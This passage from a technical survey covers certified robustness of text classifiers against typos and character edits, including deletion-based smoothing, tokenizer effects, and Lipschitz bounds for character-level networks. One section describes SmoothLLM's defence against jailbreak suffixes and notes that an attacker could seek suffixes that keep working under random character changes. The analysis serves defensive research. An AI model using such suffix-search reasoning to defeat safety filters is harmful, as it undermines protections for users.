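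An adversary who can only insert or only delete characters is weaker, so the radius can be larger. In the example above it is 6 for insertions alone and 21 for deletions alone. *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* count the edits that turn the altered text back into the original, so the row marked "insertion" in their tables applies to an adversary who deletes. Using that row for an adversary who inserts gives a false certificate. Suppose F answers "legitimate" unless its input contains the symbol §. An ordinary email then has a score of 1. After someone inserts seven § symbols, the noise at p = 0.9 removes all of them only 0.9⁷ = 48% of the time, so the majority answer flips and the true limit for insertions is 6, not 21.

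### Malware detection with raw bytes

*RS-Del* tests the method on a detector that labels Windows programs as malicious or harmless. The base classifier is MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a file's bytes directly, so this experiment involves no subword tokenizer. The researchers trained it on files with randomly deleted bytes because smoothing usually works poorly with a conventionally trained classifier. They set its decision threshold so that it raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files.

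With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the smoothed detector labelled 96.5% of the 13,904 test files correctly, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network. Certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%. The paper reports that the method takes on the order of 1,000 queries, although its sample sizes add up to 5,000 per file. Trying every variant within 128 edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries.

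A radius of 128 bytes is small compared with a whole program, but it can matter in practice. When the researchers ran hand-written detection rules of the kind security companies use, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

The median certified radius was 137 bytes, which is what the formula gives when all 4,000 copies agree. For a typical file, the radius was therefore limited by the deletion rate rather than by uncertainty about the label. Raising the rate to 99.9% increased the median radius to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%. Deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy more on a second, larger collection of files, from 98.9% to 86.9%.

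The threshold v can also favour one label. The researchers lowered it for malicious files, which raised the median radius of those files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large needs a threshold of about 0.05, so a file counts as malicious if the model labels one in twenty of its copies malicious. Harmless files then have much smaller radii, but this matters less because few attackers want a harmless file to trigger an alarm.

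### What character deletion does to subwords

Deleting 99.5% of the characters leaves about 1,250 bytes of a 250,000-byte file, but only about one character of a 200-character message. Texts are much shorter than programs, so they cannot tolerate such high deletion rates, and their certified radii are smaller as a result.

Even modest rates break up nearly every word. With m = 0.95, certifying one edit requires p to be at least 0.55. At that rate a six-letter word survives intact less than 1% of the time, and "the boston office closed" might become

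hbton ficed.

A subword tokenizer splits text with deleted characters into fragments that rarely occur together in ordinary text. A pretrained network has learned little about these combinations, so it needs further training on such text. Some loss of accuracy will remain, because the deleted characters carried information that training cannot restore. A byte-level network avoids the unusual fragments but still has to classify text with the same characters missing.

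Neither *RS-Del* nor *CERT-ED* measures this loss for a subword model. *RS-Del* deletes bytes and uses a byte-level network, while *CERT-ED* uses a subword model but deletes whole words.

### CERT-ED and its unit

*CERT-ED* applies deletion noise to ordinary text classification. Its base model is RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer from the same family as BERT, which the researchers trained further on text with deletions. Its theorem uses both the winner's score and the runner-up's. If m is a lower bound on the first and m′ an upper bound on the second, the radius is

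r = floor( log((2 + m′ − m)/2) / log p ).

This helps when the losing votes are spread over several labels. With p = 0.9, m = 0.65 and m′ = 0.1, the radius is 3, whereas the formula with a fixed threshold of 0.5 gives 1.

The theorem counts edits in units of a tokenizer t, which defines what the adversary can change and is separate from RoBERTa's own tokenizer. Under the theorem, t could split text into characters, but in the experiments it splits at spaces, so the noise deletes whole words and every reported radius is a number of words.

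The following results use a deletion rate of 90%. The baseline, RanMASK, replaces words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, and its radius covers only word substitutions.

| Dataset | Average words | Undefended accuracy | RanMASK: accuracy, median radius | CERT-ED: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4%, 4 | 91.7%, 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
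| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1%, 4 | 93.2%, 5 |

*CERT-ED* plots certified accuracy against the number of texts that each certificate covers, so the curves do not directly give certified accuracy at a given radius, but the median radii give a lower bound. At least half of the spam dataset's test emails have a radius of six words or more, and the classifier mislabels 2.2% of all emails, so certified accuracy at that radius is at least 47.8%.

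These word radii also imply character radii. A character edit inside a word changes one word, while one that adds or removes a space can take two word edits. For example, changing "boston" to "bos ton" replaces "boston" with "bos" and inserts "ton". A radius of six words therefore covers any six character edits that leave the spaces unchanged, or any three character edits of any kind. Since the noise comes before RoBERTa's tokenizer, this is a certificate against typos for a pretrained subword transformer, although the paper does not present it as one.

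For typos, word deletion has an advantage over character deletion. At the same deletion rate, the largest possible radius is the same number whether counted in words or characters, and six word edits cover almost everything that six character edits do. The surviving words also remain intact, so the tokenizer produces familiar tokens. The disadvantage is that the certificate must also hold if an adversary replaces six words with different ones, which is hard when one word can decide the label. This probably explains why the median radius for film reviews is only 2. In text without spaces, each "word" may be an entire clause, and the method loses most of its value.

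The researchers also attacked 1,000 texts per dataset with DeepWordBug, which alters characters within words. At a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED raised accuracy under this attack from 43.5% to 56.9% on news topics and from 80.2% to 94.3% on spam.

### The cost of a larger radius

*CERT-ED* also reports how accuracy changes as the noise deletes more words:

| Words deleted | News topics: accuracy, median radius | Spam: accuracy, median radius |
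|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95.1%, 1 | 98.5%, 1 |
| 80% | 93.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 3 |
| 90% | 91.7%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 |
| 95% | 87.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 |
| 99% | 25.1%, 0 | 84.2%, 25 |

The spam classifier loses almost no accuracy at deletion rates up to 95%, probably because spam has many telltale words and a few of them are enough to identify it. News items average only 38 words. Raising the rate from 90% to 95% lowers accuracy on them by four points without increasing the median radius, because the less decisive vote offsets the higher ceiling on the radius. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of an average-length item contain no words, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing among four topics.

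Character deletion would probably have a steeper curve, since a tenth of the characters usually carries less information about a text than a tenth of the words. The table is therefore an optimistic guide at best.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Other methods replace words, which keeps the length of the text unchanged. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), one of the first uses of randomized smoothing for text, certifies against an adversary who swaps words for synonyms. Since "bosfon" is not a synonym of "boston", a SAFER certificate does not cover that typo at any radius.

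*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies large language models against word substitutions. It first uses a language model to reduce the input to its most important words. It then masks some of those words at random, fills the gaps with similar words, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group.

The certified radius is measured in changed words in the shortened input. A typo in the original text could lead the language model to keep different words, and the certificate does not limit how many words differ. A subword tokenizer applied before the noise creates the same obstacle, because it can also turn one edit into several.

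The size of the radius also depends on a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the meaning remains after the gaps are filled. If n is the number of words, s the number left unmasked and d the number the adversary changes, the certificate requires

winner's score − runner-up's score > 2γ [ 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The bracket is the probability that at least one changed word stays unmasked. Take 20 words, 2 of them unmasked, and a unanimous vote. With γ = 1, the certificate covers 5 changed words. With γ = 0.5, it covers 18 of the 20. A value below 1 therefore needs its own proof that it holds for every permitted edit, and an average over sampled texts would not be enough.

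Wang and colleagues prove that counting only the votes within the largest group increases the certified radius if it raises the winner's share and lowers the others'. But an edit could change which group is largest, and the bound on the unfiltered vote does not rule this out.

### Noise on tokens

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a safety filter that classifies an image and a text together. They add random noise to the image's pixel values and corrupt each text token in the region under attack with probability β, usually 0.25. This gives a joint guarantee against changes to a limited number of tokens and changes to the image within a limited distance in pixel values. They corrupt the text after tokenization, so the text part of the guarantee is measured in tokens.

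The absorbing kernel, or noise rule, replaces a token with a mask symbol, while the uniform kernel replaces it with a random vocabulary entry. Masking works badly when the adversary appends text, because noised copies of the original and edited texts can match only if every added token is masked. If each token has a 25% chance of being masked, the probability of masking three added tokens is 0.25³, or 1.6%. Random replacement can produce any token in either text, so the noised copies overlap more and the certificates are stronger.

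On 100 examples for which at least one of the compared methods gave a certificate, the joint method covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens. For tokens replaced anywhere in the text, the average was 0.33, so at least two thirds of the examples had no certificate for even one replacement. A typo that splits a word into three tokens is even harder to certify.

These certificates also use an unusually low threshold. The filter reports "unsafe" if the estimated probability of an unsafe verdict exceeds 0.000046, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. The certificate guarantees only that the probability stays above that level, so its radii are not comparable with those for a majority vote. The low threshold makes it hard to hide unsafe content, but harmless content also triggers the filter if its noisy copies are classified as unsafe that often.

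### Certificates that assume how attacks behave

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) defends chatbots against jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. Many jailbreaks add a suffix of strange characters, found by an algorithm, to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each before tokenization, runs the model on each copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak succeeded.

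The noise acts on characters, as in the first row of the earlier table, but the guarantee differs. The original certificate gives the probability that the defence succeeds against a particular suffix, under the assumption that the suffix stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. It does not show that every edit within some distance leaves the model's answer unchanged.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one: after at least k changes, the suffix still works with probability at most ε. Each copy then defeats the attack with probability at least

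(1 − ε) × Pr[at least k of the random changes fall in the suffix].

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the prompt has 240 characters, including the 100-character suffix, and the noise changes 24 characters. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted success rate falls below 5% after six changes, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. Their formula then gives a probability of about 0.93 per copy. They conclude that ten copies are enough for a 95% guarantee, though a vote of ten would succeed more than 99.9% of the time by their formula.

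That calculation requires ε to hold for the specific suffix used in the attack, but the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. If 5% of suffixes worked no matter which characters changed and the rest always failed, the average would still be 5%. The defence would then fail every time against those 5%, and adding more copies to the vote would not help. An attacker who knows about the defence has reason to look for such suffixes, and a curve fitted to earlier attacks does not bound how many exist.

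## Keeping the model but changing how its text is split

Deleting characters at random gives a certificate for any tokenizer, but it removes much of the text. Someone who has to keep a pretrained subword model can instead change how text is converted to tokens, so that a typo changes fewer tokens or none.

### Feeding the model single characters

Subword vocabularies generally include single characters or single bytes, because the tokenizer needs them to spell rare words. An engineer can therefore skip the merges and feed the network "boston" as b, o, s, t, o, n without adding any tokens to the vocabulary.

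This split, C(x), tokenizes each character separately, so a typo changes only the tokens of the edited character. If each character is one token, one character edit causes one token edit, and the amplification factor is 1. For example, "bosfon" is three token edits from "boston" with BERT's usual tokenizer, but one with C.

In vocabularies that fall back on bytes, a character without its own entry takes one token per byte. Inserting the four-byte hugging-face emoji can therefore add four tokens, and in general one edit with an arbitrary Unicode character can change up to four tokens. A certificate for five token edits then covers five typos made with ordinary Latin letters, but only one if the typo can use any Unicode character.

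Some tokenizers need a separate check because one character edit can cause more than one token edit. With BERT's ## marker, putting an "a" in front of "boston" adds the token "a" and also changes "b" to "##b", which is two token edits. A tokenizer may also rewrite the text before splitting it. For example, the Unicode form NFD breaks "é" into an "e" and a separate accent, so inserting that one character adds two.

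This split makes other proofs easier to use, though it is not itself a proof about the network. Token-deletion noise now deletes characters, so for single-token characters its certified radius is measured in characters. If the adversary can only substitute such characters, the sequence also keeps its length, and an interval proof can give each position its own box. These boxes would still widen through every layer of a deep transformer.

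### What character splitting costs

A certificate for the character-split system is useful only if that system still classifies well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks without further training. They compared the usual tokenization with single characters and with random splits finer than the usual ones. The table gives the average share of ordinary accuracy that each model kept, and its accuracy on two of the benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage).

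| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with characters | MMLU, usual → characters | BoolQ, usual → characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 71.7% → 64.4% | 84.8% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 68.2% → 44.2% | 86.2% → 69.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.5% → 30.4% | 71.0% → 61.8% |

The percentage of its score that a model keeps understates the loss, because guessing alone gives 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question. When its input is split into characters, Llama keeps about 65% of its MMLU score but only 44% of its margin over guessing, and OLMo scores close to what guessing would give.

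All three models also lost more on multiple-choice questions than on questions with free-form answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from its own output, which it splits in the usual way. A classifier that outputs a single label would not have this advantage.

Character splitting can help when spelling matters. Llama's accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%.

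The results for instruction-tuned models do not carry over to models with only pretraining, which produced mostly garbled text when given character-split prompts. These models could still recognise the words. The pretrained version of Llama repeated a given word correctly 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-tuned version. But when Zheng and colleagues asked both versions to pick out the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was correct but unusually split, they did about as well as chance. Fine-tuning a classifier on character-split text would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but this experiment did not test that.

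Splitting into characters also makes the input several times longer. *TokSuite* measured 4.40 bytes per English word, compared with 1.14 to 1.75 tokens for thirteen subword tokenizers. Attention compares every token with every other, so four times as many tokens means sixteen times as many comparisons. The text may also be too long for models with a short input limit. BERT accepts 512 tokens, or little more than 100 English words when split into characters, while the film reviews in *CERT-ED*'s tests average 231 words.

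### Training on several splits of the same text

An engineer can train the model on many splits of the same text instead of one unusual split. Kudo's subword regularization (2018) does this by sampling from the possible divisions of each word. BPE-dropout (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2020) applies the idea to byte-pair encoding (BPE). Each time the tokenizer processes a text during training, it skips each merge with probability p. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary BPE, and higher values give finer splits.

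The four toy merge rules show why dropout might help with typos. "Lower" is usually split into low, er·, while the misspelling "liwer" is split into l, i, w, er·, which is three token edits away. If dropout skips the merge of l and o during training, "lower" becomes l, o, w, er·. This is only one token edit from the misspelling, so the network has trained on a similar sequence. But the misspelling itself may still be new to the network, because dropout changes how correct words are split, not how they are spelled.

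Models that never trained this way also become less sensitive to the split. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. They gave it programming problems in the usual split and in alternative splits, and compared its internal values at the last token of the prompt. The average difference and its spread shrank during training but did not disappear, except that the average difference grew in the final layer. The success rate on alternative splits rose along with the rate on the usual split, with a large jump when instruction tuning began, but remained lower.

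Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, found another sign that the insensitivity is incomplete. They marked words in news articles and instructed ten open models to replace them. In more than 11,000 trials, a noticeable share of the "replacements" were the same word split into different tokens, such as "unbelievable" split into un, bel and ievable. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models treat the two splits as different words. However, a model would produce the same result if it failed to find a replacement and copied the word in an unusual split.

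### Why different splits are not different texts

A network that gives the same answer for every token sequence that spells x is insensitive to splits, but it may not be robust to typos. Robustness to typos requires the same answer for the usual token sequences of x and of every permitted x′. For example, a program that joins the tokens and checks whether the result is exactly "boston" ignores how the text is split, but a single wrong letter in "boston" changes its answer.

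For the same reason, averaging over splits does not give a certificate. Suppose a system classifies many random splits of a text and returns the most common label. This resembles randomized smoothing, but changing the split never removes the edited character. No split of "boston" is also a split of "bosfon", so the vote on one does not bound the vote on the other. Classifying ten splits also takes ten runs of the network, most of them on longer inputs.

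Exact insensitivity would be useful in combination with a character-level proof. If the network provably gave the same answer for the usual split T and the character split C of every text, then

f(T(x′)) = f(C(x′)) = f(C(x)) = f(T(x)).

The insensitivity would give the outer equalities, and a certificate for character-split input would give the middle one. The engineer could then certify the model on characters and deploy it with the usual, shorter tokenization. The measured losses in accuracy show that current models lack this insensitivity.

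Experiments on splits are also a poor substitute for experiments on typos. Jain and colleagues found that OLMo solved more HumanEval programming problems when the prompts contained typos than when they were spelled correctly but split differently. The two changes were not matched for strength, however, because the alternative splits lengthened the prompts more than the typos did.

Their main measure also doesn't measure robustness, because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of k splits leads to a correct answer, whereas robustness requires that all k do. If each split fails independently with probability 0.3, at least one of ten succeeds more than 99.99% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.8% of the time. A curve that rises with k therefore shows that different splits give different results.

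### Choosing a different tokenizer

A network has a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, so changing the tokenizer usually means choosing another pretrained model. Published models also differ in size and training data, which makes it hard to tell how much of a difference in robustness comes from the tokenizer.

*TokSuite* removes most of these differences. It trains fourteen models, each with a different existing tokenizer and about one billion parameters, not counting the token vectors. All have the same architecture, the same mixture of training text in five languages and the same number of training steps. Tokens that appear in several vocabularies start with the same vectors.

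The test began with simple multiple-choice questions that most of the models answered correctly, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers then altered them in ways that occur in practice, including neighbouring-key errors, missing letters and spaces, scanning errors, look-alike characters and swapped letters. The score is the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 81% counts as a 10% loss.

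The table shows six of the fourteen models on English questions. "Noise" combines several kinds of alteration, including typos. The last column estimates accuracy under noise by applying the loss to the accuracy on unaltered questions.

| Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Accuracy, unaltered | Loss, typos | Loss, all noise | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 1.75 | 88% | 8% | 10% | 79% |
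| Comma | 1.44 | 95% | 20% | 11% | 85% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4.40 | 90% | 17% | 14% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1.26 | 100% | 8% | 15% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 1.24 | 93% | 24% | 16% | 78% |
| Aya | 1.19 | 97% | 10% | 19% | 79% |

TokenMonster and Llama-3.2 lost the least accuracy under English typos. Across thirteen noise tests in all five languages, TokenMonster, Comma and ByT5 had the smallest average loss, 18%, and Aya had the largest, 25%. TokenMonster's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English. *TokSuite* suggests that TokenMonster is robust because it looks ahead before choosing a token and limits the number of ways it can split the same word.

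A small relative loss does not guarantee high accuracy. Aya's relative loss under English noise was nearly twice TokenMonster's, but TokenMonster started with lower accuracy, so both ended at about 79%. The last column is therefore the one to compare.

The differences for single kinds of error are uncertain because the tests are small. The 1,180 English questions cover 42 kinds of alteration, or about 28 questions each, so the gap between 8% and 24% under typos is only four or five questions. Results also vary by chance in training. Three models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer and different random starting values lost 9%, 9% and 14% under English noise, while losses across all fourteen tokenizers ranged from 10% to 19%.

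*TokSuite* found no significant correlation between performance on its benchmark and the number of tokens per word. In the table, Llama-3.2 uses fewer tokens per word than Comma but loses less than half as much accuracy under typos. The paper's remark that tokenizers with many whole-word entries are more vulnerable to noise therefore needs some caution.

Model size also affects robustness to noise. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the loss under English noise fell from 20% at 300 million parameters to 9% at 7 billion, but most other kinds of alteration did as much damage to the larger model as to the smaller one.

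All these results measure robustness but do not certify any prediction. Retraining to change the tokenizer also takes a lot of compute. Each of these fairly small models took three to five days on eight high-end GPUs.

### Mapping variants to one form

One *TokSuite* model, XGLM, lost only 11% on text with special Unicode styling, such as full-width or circled letters, while the average loss was 53%. Its tokenizer first applies NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces many styled characters with ordinary ones. If this step restores the original text exactly, the network receives the same tokens and its answer cannot change. This certifies robustness to those edits without adding tokens, but the network can no longer distinguish x² from x2.

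Jones and colleagues applied the same principle to typos in 2020. Their encoder maps a word and many of its misspellings to one form, which it passes to BERT. This leaves few enough distinct inputs to check them all, which is how they certified the average robust accuracy of 71.3% mentioned earlier. The encoder does not need to split words into characters, but it loses information whenever it maps two real words to the same form, which can lower accuracy even on text without typos.

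## Using character- and byte-level models instead

Jones and colleagues' encoder removes many typos before the subword tokenizer runs. A network that reads characters or bytes has no subword tokenizer, so a certificate for it doesn't need a token automaton. The proof must still bound the network's output and handle edits that change the length of the text.

### One edit to the text and to the network's input

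For a character-level network, "the boston office closed" is a sequence of 24 characters, and the typo "bosfon" changes one of them. With BERT's tokenizer, the same typo causes three token edits. A character-level model has an amplification factor of 1, and it could receive every sequence in the perturbation set as input.

A byte-level model comes close to counting each character edit as one input edit, although an edit to one emoji can still count as four. Changing the last consonant of the Korean syllable 한 to make 할 replaces one character but only one of its three bytes.

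Substitutions keep the length fixed, but insertions and deletions shift every character after them. Adding a second s to "boston" gives "the bosston office closed", where a single edit leaves 17 of the 25 positions no longer matching the original. A network that adds a learned vector for each position receives different numbers for all the later characters. If the network uses only the distances between characters, pairs on the same side of the edit stay the same distance apart, but every pair that spans it is one step further apart.

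Convolutional networks handle such shifts more easily. A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every window of neighbouring characters, so moving a stretch of text moves its outputs without changing them. If the network then adds up the outputs over all positions, only the windows near the edit can change the sum.

### How LipsLev bounds the effect of an edit

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, introduces LipsLev, a method that uses this property to certify character-level classifiers. LipsLev computes the classifier's Lipschitz constant, which here is an upper limit on how much the output can change per character edit.

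The classifier works in five steps:

1. Represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else.
2. Multiply by an embedding matrix, which gives each character a learned vector.
3. Apply convolutional filters, followed by max(0, ·), also known as ReLU.
4. Add up the resulting vectors over all positions.
5. Apply a linear layer that gives each class a score.

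After step 2, the sequence consists of vectors, so counting edits is no longer enough. LipsLev uses the edit distance with real penalty (ERP), which weights each edit by the size ‖·‖ of the vectors involved. Replacing vector a with vector b adds ‖a − b‖, and inserting or deleting a adds ‖a‖. The distance is the smallest total that turns one sequence into the other. For example, the number sequences (2, 5) and (2, 1, 5) are at distance 1, because inserting the 1 adds 1. For one-hot vectors, with size measured by the largest entry, every edit adds exactly 1, so ERP equals ordinary edit distance.

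Each step then gets its own constant:

| Step | Constant |
|---|---|
| Embedding | M(E), the larger of the longest character vector and the greatest distance between two character vectors |
| Convolution with filters of width q | M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where K_j holds the weights for the j-th place in the window |
| ReLU | 1 |
| Sum over positions | 1 |
| Final layer, comparing classes y and j | ‖w_y − w_j‖, the size of the difference between their weight vectors |

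The embedding needs both quantities because a substitution is measured by the distance between two vectors and an insertion by the length of one. The sum over positions has constant 1 because it does not depend on the order of the vectors.

Multiplying the constants bounds how much an edit can change the margin, the difference between the winner's score and another class's score. For a network with one convolutional layer,

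change in margin per edit ≤ L = ‖w_y − w_j‖ · M(K) · M(E).

With more layers, the formula has one factor M(K) per layer. Each competing class has a largest whole number r for which rL is less than the margin, and the certified radius is the smallest of these numbers. Computing the margin requires one run of the network. The constants depend only on the weights, so they only need to be computed once.

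Suppose the character vectors give M(E) = 2, the filters give M(K) = 1.5, and the final weights differ by 0.8. Then L = 0.8 × 1.5 × 2 = 2.4. A news item with a margin of 6 keeps a margin of at least 1.2 after two edits, but the lower bound falls to −1.2 after three, so its certified radius is 2.

A published constant may limit how much an edit changes the margin or how much it changes each score. If each score can change by 1 per edit, the winner's score can fall while the runner-up's rises, so the margin can shrink by 2. Anyone comparing a per-score constant with a margin therefore has to double the constant first.

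### Training for a larger margin

LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training, according to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). This makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz, so one character edit changes its output by at most 1.

Division alone does not make the classifier more robust. In the example, dividing by 2.4 reduces the constant to 1 and the margin to 2.5, but the radius is still 2. Division does change the training, however. An ordinary network can increase its margins by making all its weights larger, which also increases L. Normalisation prevents this, so the network has to learn features that separate the classes more widely for the same sensitivity to edits.

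The training objective also matters. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 1-Lipschitz network trained only to get the right answer may end up with margins near zero, which give correct but useless certificates. A common remedy is a hinge loss, which penalises every example whose margin is below the level needed for the desired radius. If each edit can shrink the margin by up to 1 and the desired radius is 2 edits, an example with a margin of 1.4 incurs a penalty of 0.6, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

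### A problem with insertions

The convolution's constant is correct for substitutions. A substituted character appears in q windows, once at each position, so each of the filter's weights multiplies it once. Adding up the resulting changes gives M(K) times the distance between the old and new character vectors.

An insertion also changes which weights apply to neighbouring characters. In a window that spans the insertion point, every character on one side of the new one moves by one place, so every product on that side can change. The published constant does not seem to account for this, and a small example contradicts it.

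Let a be the number 1 and b the number −1, and use one filter of width eight with weights −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. This gives M(E) = 2 and M(K) = 8, so one edit should change the summed output by at most 16. Take the text "abababaabababa" and insert a b between the two neighbouring a's, so that the letters alternate throughout. With zeros beyond both ends of the text, the sums are:

| Windows | Before the insertion | After the insertion |
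|---|---|---|
| away from the insertion point | 28 | 28 |
| spanning the insertion point | 12 | 32 |
| total | 40 | 60 |

The output changes by 20. Before the insertion, the two halves of a spanning window partly cancel out. Afterwards, the pattern matches the filter perfectly in every second window.

No such constant exists when the model has additional convolutional layers. Suppose a hidden layer produces the sequence 1, 1, and an edit changes it to 1, 0, 1. The ERP distance between the two sequences is zero, because inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance. But a filter with weights 1 and −1, followed by ReLU, gives outputs that sum to 1 for the first sequence and 2 for the second. Any finite constant multiplied by a distance of zero is zero, so it cannot bound this change.

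For a single convolutional layer with filters of width q, a safe bound on the effect of one insertion is q times the published constant. After an insertion, q windows contain the new character, while q − 1 windows spanned that place before. Pairing old windows with new ones leaves one new window over, and each pair and the leftover window can contribute at most M(K) · M(E). The same bound holds for deletions. In the example with L = 2.4, a filter of width 5 gives a bound of 12 per insertion, so a margin of 6 is too small to certify even one insertion. A more careful count of which weights each character moves under would give a smaller factor.

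Certificates that cover only substitutions are unaffected, however many layers the model has. LipsLev's radii for insertions and deletions need a corrected proof or an exhaustive check.

### Results on news topics

LipsLev's reported verified accuracy on AG-News is 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Because of the problem above, these figures count as certified accuracy only for substitutions. They are also low for a task on which an undefended RoBERTa labels 94.8% of items correctly.

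*CERT-ED*, which deletes whole words at random, does better with a subword model. At a deletion rate of 90%, it has a median radius of three words on AG-News and an error rate of 8.3%, so its certified accuracy at that radius is at least 41.7%. That radius covers any single character edit, including insertions and deletions, or three edits that don't change any spaces.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* reports that LipsLev is four orders of magnitude faster than existing approaches. LipsLev needs one run per text, whereas random deletion and enumeration both need thousands, so it would suit a service that must certify each message on arrival.

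An offline evaluation at distance 1 can enumerate the edited inputs instead of relying on the doubtful proof, and a small convolutional network makes this fast. A corrected formula would be more useful at distance 2.

### Why the method does not extend to transformers

Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs because it multiplies the input by itself, first to compute the weights and then to form the weighted average.

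Suppose three tokens have the values 0, t and −t, and attention compares them by multiplying their values. The first token gives all three the same weight, so its output is their average, 0. Increasing the first token's value by a tiny amount δ shifts its weights towards t and away from −t, and changes its output by about (2t² + 1)/3 times δ. This factor is 1 for t = 1 and 67 for t = 10, and it grows without bound as t increases.

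A byte-level model takes its input vectors from a table of at most a few hundred entries, so the values entering its first layer are bounded, and there is a finite bound on how fast its output can change over those inputs. But the bounds for each layer multiply. Transformers add each block's input to its output, and even if the block is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can change twice as fast as the input. Twelve layers with two such additions each give a factor of 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million.

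Researchers have built transformers with controlled Lipschitz constants. Brau and colleagues describe one that replaces the dot product in attention with the negative squared distance between the two vectors. This makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer, which is a particular drawback for byte-level models. LipsFormer uses scaled cosine similarity instead, changes the normalisation layers, and reduces the weight of each residual block's output. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they consider these designs more useful for stable training than for certification.

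### Language models that read characters or bytes

ByT5 and CANINE, both from Google researchers, showed that pretrained transformers could work without a subword vocabulary. ByT5 applies an ordinary encoder–decoder transformer to UTF-8 bytes. CANINE reads Unicode characters and shortens the sequence by a factor of four before its main layers process it.

The shortening offsets the heavy computation that attention over single characters requires (see the previous section). MambaByte avoids that computation by using a state-space model, which reads the bytes in order and updates a fixed-size memory.

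*Byte Language Models* (2026) instead keeps one position per byte throughout the network. It combines different kinds of attention and uses sparse experts, only some of which run for each byte, to reduce the computation per byte. Such a design has an advantage for certification because the network never groups bytes into segments, so a substitution doesn't change the number of positions in any layer.

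The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni et al., 2025) and H-Net (Hwang et al.) group the bytes inside the network instead. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard for a small byte-level model to predict. H-Net compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and places a boundary where they differ strongly. Predictable text ends up in long groups, so the largest part of the network runs less often.

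### How a typo changes the learned groups

*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes the design that most such models share:

1. An encoder turns each byte into a vector that depends on that byte and all the bytes before it.
2. A boundary predictor assigns each byte a probability that a segment should end there.
3. The network combines each segment into one vector, and the main language model processes these vectors.
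4. The network copies each result back to all the bytes in its segment, and a decoder predicts the next byte.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of tokenization. The next table uses invented probabilities, with a boundary wherever the probability is above 0.5.

| Text | Probability that a segment ends at each byte | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| boston | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.15, 0.20, 0.95 | boston |
| bosfon | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.20, 0.95 | bosf, on |

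The first three values are the same in both rows because the encoder does not look ahead. At the fourth byte, the typo raises the value above the threshold, so the main language model receives two vectors instead of one. All later segments shift by one position, just as "office" and "closed" did after BERT split "bosfon".

Learned boundaries are in one respect harder to bound than a subword tokenizer's. BERT's pre-tokenizer cuts at spaces, so a wrong letter in "boston" cannot change the tokens of "closed", but a learned boundary in "closed" can depend on every earlier byte, including the typo. The bound of L + 1 token edits for a piece of L bytes therefore has no equivalent for learned boundaries. A trained model may in practice ignore distant typos when it places boundaries, but someone would have to prove this for that model.

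The threshold also means that a very small change in the encoder's output can change the length of the next sequence, since moving a probability from 0.49 to 0.51 adds a whole segment. A Lipschitz bound cannot extend past the threshold unless one first shows that no permitted edit moves any probability across it.

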